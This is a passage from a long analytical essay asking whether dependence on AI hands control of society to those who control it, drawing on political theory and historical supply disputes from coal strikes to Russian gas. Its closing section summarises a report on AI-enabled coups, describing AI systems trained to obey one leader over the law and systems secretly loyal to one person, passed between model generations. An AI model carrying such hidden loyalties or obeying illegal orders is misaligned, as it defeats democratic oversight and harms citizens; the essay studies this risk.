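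Judges may also be least willing to intervene when the stakes are highest. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, contrasting the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Neither case is a good test of deep dependence. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so nobody had yet dismissed the staff or abandoned the methods it might replace. A proper test would be the loss of every American model after offices had spent ten years hiring and training people on the assumption that AI would be available.

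The Pentagon had relied on Claude for longer and for more serious work. But it had other suppliers, chose when to break with Anthropic, and had months to prepare while Anthropic still provided the service. It was also an unusually strong customer that could damage Anthropic's other business. A small country that used Claude to run its tax collection and had no second supplier ready might have had to accept terms that Hegseth could reject.

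## The objection that every society depends on its institutions

The US government was stronger than Anthropic in both disputes. Americans depend on that government far more than the Pentagon depended on Claude, yet they can vote its leaders out. People who reject the argument that dependence on AI gives control of society to whoever controls the AI often start from this fact.

A pensioner in Copenhagen depends on public authorities to pay her pension, run her hospital, police her street and settle disputes over who owns her flat. A bank holds her savings, and her food reaches her through trade among thousands of strangers. She couldn't replace any of this without severe hardship. A few ministers could in principle do her more harm in a week than the loss of every AI system in the world would. But they can't tell her which newspaper to read, and they leave office when they lose an election.

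Her dependence on the state is extreme, the state has leverage over her, and identifiable people direct it. But the conclusion is false, because voters, judges and rivals restrain those people. So dependence doesn't imply control, and anyone worried about AI should examine what restrains the people who control it before looking at how many people use it.

### The state as an artificial agent

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes compared the state to a machine and described it as an "Artificiall Man", stronger than the natural people who built it for their protection. Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, extends the comparison to corporations. He argues that people assembled both kinds of organisation out of other people, that both can act on a scale no individual can match, and that both work regardless of who staffs them. People came to rely on them and grew richer, healthier and longer-lived,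 though states also acquired the means to kill everyone. If Runciman is right, people have depended on powerful artificial agents for centuries.

Hobbes is awkward to cite for this objection because he reasoned from people's need for protection to their duty to obey, which is close to the argument the objection is supposed to answer. In *Leviathan*, written around the time of the English Civil War, he argued that life without a state is so dreadful that people should accept almost any ruler, even a foolish one, and leave that ruler's power undivided. But he was recommending absolute rule, not claiming that dependence always produces it. People in countries with elections and independent courts have since had a state's protection without absolute rule.

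### Markets, bureaucracies and AI models

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that large AI models resemble markets, bureaucracies and elections more than they resemble intelligent agents. A price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, and an election result condenses millions of opinions into a decision. Both leave out a great deal. A language model similarly condenses an enormous body of human writing and lets people rework it. Humans have always relied on institutions that handle information for them, so relying on one more is not new.

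Dependence does not always imply control. Societies depend on markets, for example, but no one can switch off the market for bread. The example applies less well to AI models, because they have owners. Farrell and colleagues themselves warn that concentrated ownership may let those owners keep the benefits at other people's expense.

Even markets can give some people an advantage over others. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) describes grain trading in nineteenth-century Chicago, where standard grades let buyers purchase wheat without inspecting it. But the owners of grain elevators, who bought from farmers, could mix just enough good grain into poor grain to sell the whole batch at the higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble organising against a scheme that looked technical and was hard to explain. People who suspect that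 an AI system's answers favour its owner may have the same difficulty.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case for continuity. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. People would keep control of it through audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs, and supervising AI would become a growing part of their jobs. If they are right, legislatures and courts would have time to adapt before society came to depend on AI completely.

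But gradual change doesn't guarantee this. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens replies that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first even if AI isn't continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, the area where the fight over Claude took place. They predicted that AI wouldn't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat professional canvassers at winning donations, which is some evidence against that prediction. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that donations are a poor test, because people often give willingly.

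Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is about whether humans stay in control of machines. The argument about AI's controllers concerns which humans have control, so it could be right even if machines never take over. Narayanan and Kapoor do consider concentration of power a bigger problem than AI accidents, which is partly why they want powerful AI to be widely available.

### What restrains a government

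Elections let the people who depend on a government replace the people who run it. Voters have little control over individual decisions, since each has one vote to cover thousands of them, but a government that expects an election has a reason not to anger most of the country.

Courts and legislatures can act between elections. In July 1974 the US Supreme Court ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over tape recordings that implicated him in covering up a burglary. Nixon commanded the armed forces, and the Court had no means of forcing him to comply. He did so anyway, while Congress was preparing to impeach him, and resigned about two weeks after the ruling.

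Private wealth also restrains governments. In September 2022 the British prime minister, Liz Truss, announced large tax cuts without explaining how she would pay for them. Investors sold government bonds, borrowing costs jumped, and she announced her resignation less than four weeks later after losing her own party's support. Private wealth also pays for newspapers, lawyers and opposition parties. But it can obstruct a good government as easily as a bad one, which is one reason to worry about AI companies that grow rich enough to do so.

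All these restraints depend on people acting on a court's ruling or a vote. Étienne de La Boétie, a French writer, asked in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1550, how one man could rule millions. A tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, he wrote, and gets the rest of his power from the people he oppresses. If they stopped supporting him, he would fall without anyone overthrowing him. La Boétie thought people kept supporting the tyrant partly out of habit and partly out of self-interest. In his account, half a dozen favourites profit from the tyrant, six hundred people profit from the favourites, and six thousand more profit from the six hundred.

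David Hume's essay "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741) also argues that rulers have only opinion to support them, because force is always on the side of the governed. But Hume added that a ruler doesn't need everyone's good opinion. A Roman emperor could drive his subjects like animals as long as he won over his guards.

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, built a theory of resistance on the same idea in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that rulers need workers, skills, materials, recognised authority and ways to punish people, and that all of these depend on cooperation that people can withdraw.

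In a coup in March 1920, rebel troops seized Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants wouldn't carry out his orders, the central bank wouldn't pay him, and a general strike stopped transport, electricity and water. Kapp gave up within days. He had taken over the offices on which Germans depended, but he couldn't make them work. The strikers lost their own water and electricity, so people will sometimes go without necessities for a short time to resist a takeover.

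People who refuse alone take a serious risk, and refusal can fail even when many join in. In Beijing in June 1989, enough soldiers obeyed for the army to clear the protesters from the city. Refusal would matter less if AI did the work of the people whose obedience a ruler needs.

### When dependence becomes domination

The political theorist Frank Lovett gives a useful account of what separates the pensioner from a tyrant's subject in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010). One party dominates another to the extent that three conditions hold together:

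- The weaker party depends on the relationship, so leaving it would be costly.
- The stronger party has more power over the weaker one than the reverse.
- The stronger party's power is arbitrary, because no effective rules, procedures or goals known to everyone involved constrain it.

These conditions resemble the premises about dependence, leverage and the absence of checks, and all of them come in degrees. The pensioner depends very heavily on her government and has far less power than it does, but Danish law gives the government little arbitrary power. A small firm that relies on one AI supplier may be much less dependent than the pensioner but have fewer rules to protect it.

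Lovett's test is whether rules bind the powerful, regardless of whether the rules are good. Suppose a law required AI companies to charge poor countries ten times as much, and courts enforced it exactly. The companies' pricing power wouldn't be arbitrary on Lovett's account, though poor countries would have good reason to complain. The philosopher Philip Pettit sets a stricter test in *Republicanism* (1997), where he counts power as arbitrary unless something forces its holder to take account of the interests and opinions of the people it affects. Combining the two, we can define arbitrary power as power that its holder can use at will, without effective rules or having to answer to those affected.

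Pettit argues that such power takes away people's freedom even if its holder never uses it. A slave with a kind master may go for years without an unwelcome order, but he is still unfree. He has to watch the master's moods and keep him friendly, because the kindness could end at any time. Similarly, officials who rely on an AI supplier might drop a tax from a draft bill because they are worried about how the supplier would react. The supplier would have made no threat and might not even know about the tax.

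Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two of Pettit's critics, think freedom depends on how likely interference is. They would say that customers lose very little freedom if their supplier will almost certainly never cut anyone off. This reply is reasonable when something stable, such as a court or the supplier's need for revenue, keeps the probability low. It is weaker when the low probability depends on the character of the current managers, because a sale of the company or a change of chief executive could suddenly raise the risk.

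A company could also dominate some people without controlling society. If it could stop a country's disability payments at will, it would dominate the people who live on them, even if it had no influence over the courts or foreign policy. So some people could have a serious complaint about their dependence on AI even if that dependence gave no one control of society.

### What dictatorships show

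The comparison with governments seems less reassuring when it includes dictatorships. North Koreans rely on their state for work, housing and permission to travel, and a small group decides what their society does. Even a country with working elections may deny the vote to some of the people who depend on its government. Swiss women relied on their state as much as Swiss men did, but they couldn't vote in national elections until 1971.

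Denmark is a counterexample to the claim that dependence implies control, while in North Korea the two occur together. We can't infer from either case whether dependence makes control more likely. Nearly every modern society depends on a state, so we can only compare degrees of dependence, and countries that differ in how much they depend on the state also differ in many other ways.

Deeper dependence could plausibly make control easier. Leon Trotsky, who had helped to found the Soviet state and then fell out with its rulers, wrote in *The Revolution Betrayed* (1937) that where the state is the only employer, opposition means slow starvation. He said that the old rule "who does not work shall not eat" had given way to "who does not obey shall not eat". A journalist who can't find another job has to consider how she would feed her children before she criticises the government.

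Dependence can therefore weaken the checks that are supposed to make it safe. This is a problem for the objection, which assumes that a society's checks stay the same however dependent it becomes. Denmark's checks survive heavy dependence on the state partly because Danes can also earn a living outside the state.

Checks also take time and effort to build. Farrell and colleagues list libel law and peer review as restraints on print, and deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission as restraints on markets. They stress that these came from long campaigns and needed constant revision. Americans had depended on banks for generations before the US government began insuring deposits nationally in 1934. By then thousands of banks had failed, and many people had lost their savings.

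The harm can be enormous when no one can contradict those in charge. Farrell and Shalizi recount how provincial officials in Maoist China exaggerated their harvests. The central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. The rulers' power let them take the grain, but it also gave officials a reason to hide the truth from them.

### What restrains an AI company

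AI companies face some of the restraints that governments face, but not others.

| Restraint | On an elected government | On an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of leaders | By voters | By boards and shareholders; users have no vote |
| Courts | Can block laws and orders | Can enforce contracts, competition law and regulation |
| People leaving | Emigration, which is costly for most | Switching supplier, which is easy for many but hard for some |
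| Rivals | Opposition parties, legislatures, private wealth | Competitors, cloud companies, governments |
| Need for cooperation | Officials, soldiers, taxpayers | Engineers, data-centre staff, paying customers |

AI users are better off than citizens in one respect, since most people can switch chatbots in an afternoon but few can move to another country. So the lack of elections at AI companies matters more as it gets harder for users to leave.

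In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the staff got the decision reversed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. This fits La Boétie's account of power, since the board had the legal authority but needed people to keep working. But the employees protected the chief executive from the body that was supposed to supervise him. They also acted on their own judgement and interests, and were not accountable to OpenAI's users.

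Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets and regulators to discipline AI companies, as they did with driverless cars. Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. But they concede that this worked less well for social media, where harm is much harder to trace to a company's product and regulators were slow. A cut-off resembles a car crash, since everyone can see what happened and who did it. Steering is harder to trace, like the harms of social media, so markets and regulators would probably restrain it less.

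Elections also offer less protection when the AI comes from abroad. The pensioner can vote against Danish ministers but not against the American officials who could cut off a US-made model that her hospital uses. So the comparison with governments is most reassuring for AI that a country's own institutions can control.

### Governing AI through the same state

People who find the objection convincing often add that society can govern AI through its existing institutions. Smith, in a review of *The Handover*, reads Runciman as saying that states and corporations will be the best means of restraining AI. TUM's lecture notice *Digital Democracies Lecture Series hosts David Runciman* (2024) is more cautious, saying that societies must make the checks and balances they apply to governments and corporations relevant to AI.

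The events of 2026 support part of this reply. In The Korea Times' *AI supremacy*, the venture capitalist Daniel Shin claims that in some areas a private AI company's influence extends beyond a government's regulatory reach. This hardly describes the United States, where one order in June took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline worldwide, but it is much more plausible for other countries. In Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato points out that the European Union writes detailed rules for AI while depending heavily on foreign providers. It can fine those providers or ban their products, but a ban would also deprive its own hospitals and offices of the service.

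Fortunato also doubts that governments will always want to restrain AI companies. He argues that large technology firms and populist politicians both see regulators and independent courts as obstacles. The feud between Anthropic and the Trump administration shows that such firms and politicians can also be bitter opponents. But that feud didn't give AI users more say, since the government demanded fewer limits on its own use of Claude.

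### When the state needs the AI too

The reply assumes that the state could still function during a dispute with an AI supplier. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that people can delegate decisions without losing control as long as they keep ways to change the arrangement. But the institutions that would change it may come to depend on the same AI.

A capable state can cancel out the supplier's advantage completely, as the bargaining example shows. In that example, a breakdown would make society lose 60 and the supplier lose 20, and the supplier received half the difference, which was 20. Now suppose the state can credibly threaten to ban the supplier's other products if it withdraws its AI, and that the ban would make the supplier lose another 40 and bring society nothing. The supplier would then lose 60 in total, so the payment falls to ½ × (60 − 60) = 0.

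But suppose inspectors use the supplier's AI to enforce such bans, and without it they could stop only half the sales. The ban would then cost the supplier 20, and the payment would rise to ½ × (60 − 40) = 10. If inspectors could enforce nothing without the AI, the payment would return to 20. The state would still have the legal power to ban sales, but it would be less able to enforce a ban during a dispute with the supplier, which is when it would need that power.

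States are unlikely to lose all such powers. The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 with an order that a few officials could have drafted by hand, and police can enter a data centre without a language model. But stopping a supplier is much easier than replacing what it supplies. If only one system could pay pensions, a government able to shut it down might still decide not to, because millions of pensioners would go unpaid.

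Officials may also need AI to decide what to do. Farrell and Shalizi note that the Pentagon's under secretary for research wants staff to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. If staff come to trust those checks, whoever trains the agents will have some influence over how the Pentagon interprets the strategy. The conflict of interest would be more obvious if a regulator asked an AI system to summarise complaints about the company that made it. Officials could read a sample of the complaints themselves, provided they still had the time and knowledge.

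Governments can't easily avoid depending on AI by refusing to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that people already turn to chatbots for help with complicated tax and welfare rules, and warn that if governments adopt AI too slowly, private companies may take over basic public functions with less accountability. Even if a tax office kept its own staff and paper procedures, most taxpayers could still learn what they owe from a company's chatbot.

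A government could try to escape dependence on suppliers by taking control of the AI itself. The blog post *Will AGI destabilize liberal institutions?* describes the difficulty using the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies must stay in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to enforce the law but not so strong that society can't restrain it. Runciman likewise asks what would happen if the state's power were combined with the computer's in ways people couldn't control. If the pensioner's government controlled the AI, no company could threaten to cut it off. But the ministers who pay her pension would also control the system she asks about their record, and they could tilt its answers before the next election.

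## What earlier dependence on infrastructure shows

Societies depended on canals, coal mines and pipelines long before they had computers. Someone could usually stop the supply, and sometimes they did. The cases differ in who had that power, what they demanded and how much of it they got.

### Irrigation and despotism

Karl August Wittfogel made the boldest claim of this kind in *Oriental Despotism* (1957). Farmers in dry river valleys can't grow enough food without canals, dams and flood banks. Wittfogel argued that these works need a large bureaucracy to conscript labourers and share out water, which can then use the same staff and records to tax and police everyone. In his account, landowners, priests and merchants never become strong enough to restrain it. He thought this explained the power of rulers in ancient Egypt, Mesopotamia and imperial China, among others. His theory includes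 all four premises of the argument about AI, applied to water instead of computers.

Later researchers doubted that the canals came before the states. The archaeologist Robert Adams, who surveyed ancient settlements in Mesopotamia, found that states there were older than the largest canal networks. Karl Butzer argued in *Early Hydraulic Civilization in Egypt* (1976) that villagers and local officials managed the Nile's flood basins with little direction from the centre. Egypt still had an absolute ruler, but if Butzer is right, his power didn't come from controlling the water.

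Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes how farmers around Valencia, in Spain, have run their own irrigation canals for centuries. They elect the officials who share out the water, and a court of fellow farmers settles disputes. An official who kept a gate shut in a dry summer could ruin a farmer's crop, but neighbours can see whether the gate is shut, and the farmers can replace him. These canals serve people who live near one another, so they are a better model for a town's AI system than for one that serves half the world.

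Wittfogel may still have been partly right that dependence on irrigation makes autocracy more likely. *Irrigation and Autocracy* (Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender, 2017) used climate and geography to identify countries whose farming depended on irrigation. These countries score about six points lower on a 21-point scale of democracy than countries with rain-fed farming. The paper's explanation is that landed elites, rather than Wittfogel's bureaucracy, monopolised water and fertile land. Dry countries also differ from wet ones in other ways, but this is some evidence that a few people are more likely to control a society if it depends on a supply they can monopolise.

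### Coal miners and oil workers

*Carbon democracy* (Mitchell, 2009) argues that coal gave power to people who didn't own it. By 1900, railways and canals carried enormous amounts of energy from a few coalfields to cities that had no comparable source. The miners, railwaymen and dockers who worked at the junctions of this network could halt it. Miners were also hard to supervise, because they worked in pairs in separate underground chambers and decided for themselves where to cut.

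Striking coal workers mostly wanted better pay, shorter hours and safer work. After two waves of German coal strikes in 1889, Kaiser Wilhelm II abandoned Bismarck's hard line and backed labour reforms. Mitchell thinks decades of strike threats also helped push industrialists into accepting the welfare state and votes for all.

In Mitchell's account, oil weakened the workers. Oil rises under its own pressure, so extracting it takes fewer people, and they stay above ground where managers can watch them. A tanker can change course if a strike closes one port, whereas coal often had a single route to its users. Mitchell says American planners promoted Europe's switch to oil after the Second World War partly to undermine the coal miners.

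Oil workers could still stop the flow. In 1948, strikers in Iraq shut down a pumping station that other stations relied on for fuel. After two weeks the company surrounded them with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off their food. They set out to march to Baghdad, but police trapped them on the way, and the strike leaders went to prison.

Historians have given reasons to doubt parts of this story. Roy Church and Quentin Outram, in *Strikes and Solidarity* (1998), found that most British pits had no strikes in most years, so miners were less uniformly militant than the famous disputes suggest. Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues in *More and More and More* (2024) that new fuels have generally added to the use of old ones instead of replacing them. That is true worldwide, but western Europe, which matters most to Mitchell's argument, did come to burn less coal. The history of voting also fits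 Mitchell's theory only loosely. Denmark had hardly any coal but gave many men the vote in 1849, while Prussia, which had the Ruhr coalfield, gave richer taxpayers more weight in elections until 1918.

British miners' later disputes suggest that their power depended partly on the government being unprepared for a stoppage. In July 1925 the government wasn't ready for a coal stoppage that other unions had promised to support, so it subsidised miners' wages for nine months. It used that time to stock coal and recruit volunteers. The general strike that began when the subsidy ended lasted nine days. The miners held out alone for months before returning to longer hours and lower pay.

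In the winter of 1973–74, with oil scarce, another dispute with the miners put much of British industry on a three-day week. Prime Minister Edward Heath called an election on the question of who governed Britain and lost office, and his successors settled with the miners. When the miners struck again ten years later, Margaret Thatcher's government had stockpiled coal at power stations and could burn more oil, and many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The strikers returned to work after a year, without an agreement.

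Britain needed coal in every one of these disputes, but the miners won only when the government was unprepared.

### How the US government replaced its air traffic controllers

In 1981, US airlines carried 800,000 passengers a day and hospitals relied on air transport for blood supplies, according to *More than a Labor Dispute*. Air traffic controllers employed by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept the aircraft apart. Airways, a trade publication, reported that the controllers' union wanted a 32-hour week and pay rises worth $600 million over three years, and was offered $40 million. *Air Traffic Control System*, a report by federal safety investigators at the NTSB, found that about 11,400 of the 17,272 controllers walked out on 3 August.

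The union expected air traffic to halt almost immediately, according to AIN (2006), another trade publication. Federal employees had no legal right to strike, and President Ronald Reagan gave the strikers 48 hours to return to work. He then dismissed nearly all who stayed out. The strikers got none of what they had asked for, and their union lost its legal status.

The government won the air traffic controllers' strike because it had spent at least two years preparing a fallback. *Technology as strikebreaker*, a master's thesis (Hamlin, 1985), describes how the FAA renewed the qualifications of just over a thousand managers who had once been controllers. *The Economics of the Air Controllers' Strike*, in Dollars & Sense, reports that the agency had published its strike plans the November before the strike.

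Before the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike, the FAA had prepared separate plans for handling 20%, 50% and 75% of normal traffic, according to its staff magazine, *World* (1981). At ten o'clock on the first morning, officials saw that about 30% of controllers were staying on the job and chose the 50% plan. They halved peak-hour traffic at the 23 busiest airports and moved flights into quieter hours. Within days they were handling at least 75% of normal traffic.

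Hamlin reports that about 3,000 supervisors became full-time controllers and that the armed forces lent about 800 more. With the managers and the controllers who had stayed, this made a workforce of roughly 10,700, or 62% of its previous size. Controllers now directed traffic for at least six hours a day, up from three and a half to four. If everyone worked those hours, the total hours spent directing traffic hardly fell. The FAA also closed 70 quiet towers, merged neighbouring sectors of airspace and at first kept most small aircraft from flying on instruments.

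The NTSB concluded that the FAA hadn't compromised its basic procedures, but airlines could fly only 75% to 83% of their earlier schedules. In March 1986, nearly five years after the strike, *Aviation Safety*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the system still had far fewer fully qualified controllers than before.

When the strikers walked out, they left the towers and radar behind for others to use. An AI supplier might not share this further weakness, because a company that withdrew a closed model would take away the equipment as well as the labour.

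### What Russia got for its gas

Unlike the controllers, Russia owned what it withheld, which was natural gas. Before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia supplied 45% of the European Union's gas imports, according to the Warsaw research institute OSW (2026). Germany got about 55% of its gas from Russia. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germans wanted to "destroy our entire economy" by giving up Russian gas.

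Studies financed by trade unions and business groups predicted that a cut-off of Russian gas would reduce German output by 6% to 12%. Another group of economists predicted 1% to 3%. Three economists from that second group, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, later compared the forecasts with what happened. In *The Power of Substitution* (2023), they report that German output grew by almost 2% in 2022, even though Russia had completely stopped deliveries through the main pipeline by the end of August. Output shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Production of chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%, but total industrial production fell only slightly.

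They were judging their own forecast, and nobody knows exactly how Germany would have done with Russian gas. But the 12% estimate could be right only if the economy had been on course to grow by about 12%, which is implausible. Output also understates the hardship. Real wages in Germany fell more in 2022 than in any year since records began in 1950, partly because energy was so expensive.

Germany bought gas elsewhere and used about 20% less of it. The paper explains how even a very limited ability to replace gas with other things can prevent a collapse. In a standard model of production, let g be the fraction of the usual gas that remains and s the share of gas in production costs. The "elasticity of substitution", σ, measures how readily other inputs can stand in for gas. Then:

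output as a fraction of normal = [s × g^(1 − 1/σ) + (1 − s)]^(1/(1 − 1/σ))

If σ is zero, nothing can replace gas, so losing 20% of it cuts output by 20%. Moll and colleagues calculate that with σ at only 0.05, the loss would be 2.7%. The formula gives that figure if gas makes up about 1% of costs: [0.01 × 0.8^(−19) + 0.99]^(−1/19) is about 0.973.

With the same numbers, though, losing half the gas would reduce output by about 36%. Germany lost more than half of its usual supply, but it bought enough gas from other countries that small savings could cover the remaining shortage. A society that lost its AI supply might likewise face inconvenience rather than ruin if it could replace most of what it lost.

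Russia seems to have gained more from the fear of a gas cut-off than from the cut-off itself. It wanted European companies to pay for gas in roubles and European governments to stop opposing its war in Ukraine. Germany kept importing Russian gas, and many observers thought it softened its support for Ukraine partly because it feared retaliation. European officials were reluctant to tell companies whether they could pay in roubles. Gazprom, the Russian gas monopoly, had made the threat more frightening by keeping Germany's largest gas storage site almost empty in 2021.

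Moll and colleagues calculate that Germany could have coped if Russian gas had stopped in March 2022, with its gas stores still about a quarter full at the end of the following winter. If so, Germany's leaders made concessions because they underestimated how well the country could manage without that gas. A supplier's leverage depends on how well its customers think they could manage without it, and customers who have never tried may be badly wrong.

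Once Russia had stopped the gas, it had much less left to threaten Europe with. The EU did not abandon Ukraine, and in January 2026 it adopted a ban on all Russian gas imports that takes full effect by the end of 2027. Russia's share of EU gas imports fell to about 12% in 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Where does the EU's gas come from?* But the move away from Russian gas was slow and incomplete. Euronews' *EU spends €10.2 billion on Russian Arctic gas ahead of import ban* (2026) reported in December that Europe was still buying heavily.

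Europe also replaced some of its dependence on Russia with dependence on the United States. American gas deliveries quadrupled between 2021 and 2025, and the US has supplied 62% of the EU's liquefied gas imports so far in 2026, according to TRT Haber's *AB'nin Rus gazından çıkış sürecinde ABD'ye bağımlılık riski büyüyor*. In November, after lobbying by the US and other suppliers, EU negotiators agreed to postpone rules on methane emissions from imported fuel by two years, Berliner Zeitung's *Kurz vor Russland-LNG-Verbot* reported, citing Bloomberg. Gas prices had almost tripled since February, which gave the suppliers more bargaining power. But the EU's energy commissioner still rejected a reported American plan to bring Russian gas back, which suggests that supplying gas gives the US a veto over some EU decisions but nothing close to control.

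### A company that came to rule

The East India Company, an English trading company founded in 1600, gained control of a society. It minted coins, collected taxes, ran courts and commanded about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army, according to a Bloomberg column by Gautam Mukunda that Investor.bg published in Bulgarian. Mukunda compares the Company with today's AI companies. He writes that the Company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765 and then raised them during a famine that killed at least a million people.

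The East India Company gained Bengal through war, not by supplying something Indians couldn't do without. It defeated the province's ruler at Plassey in 1757, after conspiring with one of his commanders, and won another war before the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

Dependence mattered more afterwards. Under treaties called subsidiary alliances, Indian princes paid the Company for military protection, accepted its control of their foreign policy and often gave up troops of their own. In 1801 the Company made the ruler of Awadh, a large state in northern India, hand over about half his territory to pay for its soldiers. It annexed the rest in 1856. The ruler could hardly refuse, because he depended on the Company for military protection and it had more armed force than he did. Of these cases, this one comes closest to the argument's conclusion.

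The British state took 85 years to reclaim the Company's powers. In 1773 Parliament rescued the Company from near-bankruptcy with a loan and began regulating its government in India. A law of 1784 put its political decisions under a board of ministers. A law of 1813 ended most of its trading monopoly, and another in 1833 ended its trade. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over its lands and army.

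Parliament could act because the Company depended on it for loans and charter renewals. But many members had reasons to protect the Company. Mukunda says that in the 1770s almost a quarter of the House of Commons held shares in the Company or received payments from it. Indians came under a new ruler but still could not vote. If an AI company dominated people abroad, its home government might likewise restrain it without giving those people any more say.

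### What decided the outcomes

| Case | Fallback of those who needed the supply | Time to prepare | Who ran the system | Who had more force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British coal, 1973–74 | Weak, with oil scarce | Little | Miners | The state | Miners won higher pay |
| British coal, 1984–85 | Coal stocks, oil and working pits | Years | Miners, but divided | The state | Miners lost |
| US air traffic, 1981 | Supervisors, military controllers, fewer flights | At least two years | Controllers | The state | Controllers lost |
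| Russian gas, 2022 | Other suppliers, stored gas, lower use | Months | Russia and its gas company | Neither could dictate to the other | Russia won little and lost most of its market |
| Awadh, 1801 | No army able to resist | Decades, largely unused | The Company's troops | The Company | The ruler lost half his territory |

The state had more force than the miners in both British disputes, yet it lost the first. Soldiers can't quickly replace thousands of skilled miners. Reagan's government could use military air traffic controllers because it had prepared everything else they needed. Force by itself did little to restore a supply, but it helped a great deal in taking territory or arresting strikers.

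Miners and controllers had leverage because they ran the system, but they were trying to improve their own conditions and had no way to govern anyone. Russia had wider political aims but achieved little. Only the Company turned a customer's dependence into control of a society, and it used an army to do so. An AI supplier without an army looks more like Russia in 2022 than like the Company, unless governments come to rely on its systems for their own police and armed forces. Whether AI could also take away the power that miners and controllers had to stop a system is a separate question.

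### How much hand-picked cases can prove

Valencia, Awadh, Denmark and North Korea don't show how likely dependence is to lead to control. Five cases are also too few to separate the effects of four causes, especially when those causes occur together. For example, Thatcher's government had a good fallback because it had taken time to prepare, so it is hard to say how much the fallback and the time each contributed.

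Writers also tend to pick disputes in which somebody stopped the supply, which makes suppliers look weaker than they are. A threat that works often leaves no such event to record, because the other side gives in first. If Russia had kept the gas flowing and Germany had stayed cautious about Ukraine for another ten years, Russia would have gained more, but few people would cite the case as a test of leverage.

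They also leave out cases where people depended on infrastructure and its operators never used it to gain power. Millions of people depend on a city waterworks whose engineers could shut off their taps but have never made political demands. Historians seldom write about such cases. *Irrigation and Autocracy* largely avoids both problems because it selected countries by climate, regardless of whether anyone had seized power in them. Of the evidence here, it most clearly supports the claim that dependence makes control more likely.

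## Whether AI lets rulers do without people's cooperation

Many writers who think AI differs from earlier institutions are thinking of people's power to refuse to cooperate. Armies, ministries and companies have always consisted of people, any of whom might refuse. Kapp's 1920 coup in Germany failed because officials, bankers and workers wouldn't do their jobs for him. But refusal can fail when the people refusing can be replaced, as in 1981, when the US government defeated an air traffic controllers' strike by finding other people to do the work. If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and employees, whoever controlled it would need far fewer people to cooperate.

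This claim bears on the fourth premise because the controllers' need for other people is one of the checks on them. In Emerson's terms, AI could increase the controllers' net power by reducing their dependence on everyone else, even if nobody else used AI. This differs from the leverage a supplier gains when a society comes to need its AI.

### How many people a ruler has to keep happy

*Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, gave an early version of the argument. It drew on the theory that leaders keep power by rewarding a "winning coalition", the people whose support they need. A leader who could automate repression cheaply and reliably might stop rewarding them.

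Suppose a ruler has $10 billion a year to spend on loyalty. If he needs a million soldiers and police officers, he can pay each $10,000. If machines do most of their work and he needs only 10,000 technicians, he can pay each $1 million and ignore everyone else. AI might let a ruler manage with fewer guards than Hume's emperor needed, so it could weaken this check long before it replaced everybody.

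Soldiers are also a danger to the ruler they protect. Paine (2022) points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that a dictator's army can betray him by staging a coup or by standing aside during an uprising. A machine that reliably obeyed him would do neither.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) extends the argument from force to production. Even feudal lords needed peasants to grow their food, and clerks and blacksmiths to run their estates. Carvalho imagines a wealthy family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then farm the family's land and do its housework. The family would need no workers or customers, and it would pay little tax because it would buy and sell almost nothing.

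Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an extreme outcome he is not predicting. He adds that it could happen without a few companies monopolising AI. If AI became so cheap that anyone could run it, nobody could gain power by threatening to cut off access, but the rich might still stop needing everyone else. Cheap AI would help everyone else too, though only if they had land and machines to use it with.

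### From obedient machines to a coup

Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how a few people could take over a democracy this way. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI could remove that obstacle in several ways.

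One risk is that AI systems will be openly loyal to a single leader. In one of the report's scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival hurries to buy robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey his orders. The designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. Some of the robots would therefore carry out an illegal order, even though nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

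An AI system might also appear to serve the institution that bought it while being secretly loyal to one person. Forethought thinks the heads of AI companies are the most likely to arrange this, especially if AI systems have taken over most of the work of developing new ones, because few employees would then be able to notice. This loyalty might pass from one generation of systems to the next and reach the army before any general knew to look for it.

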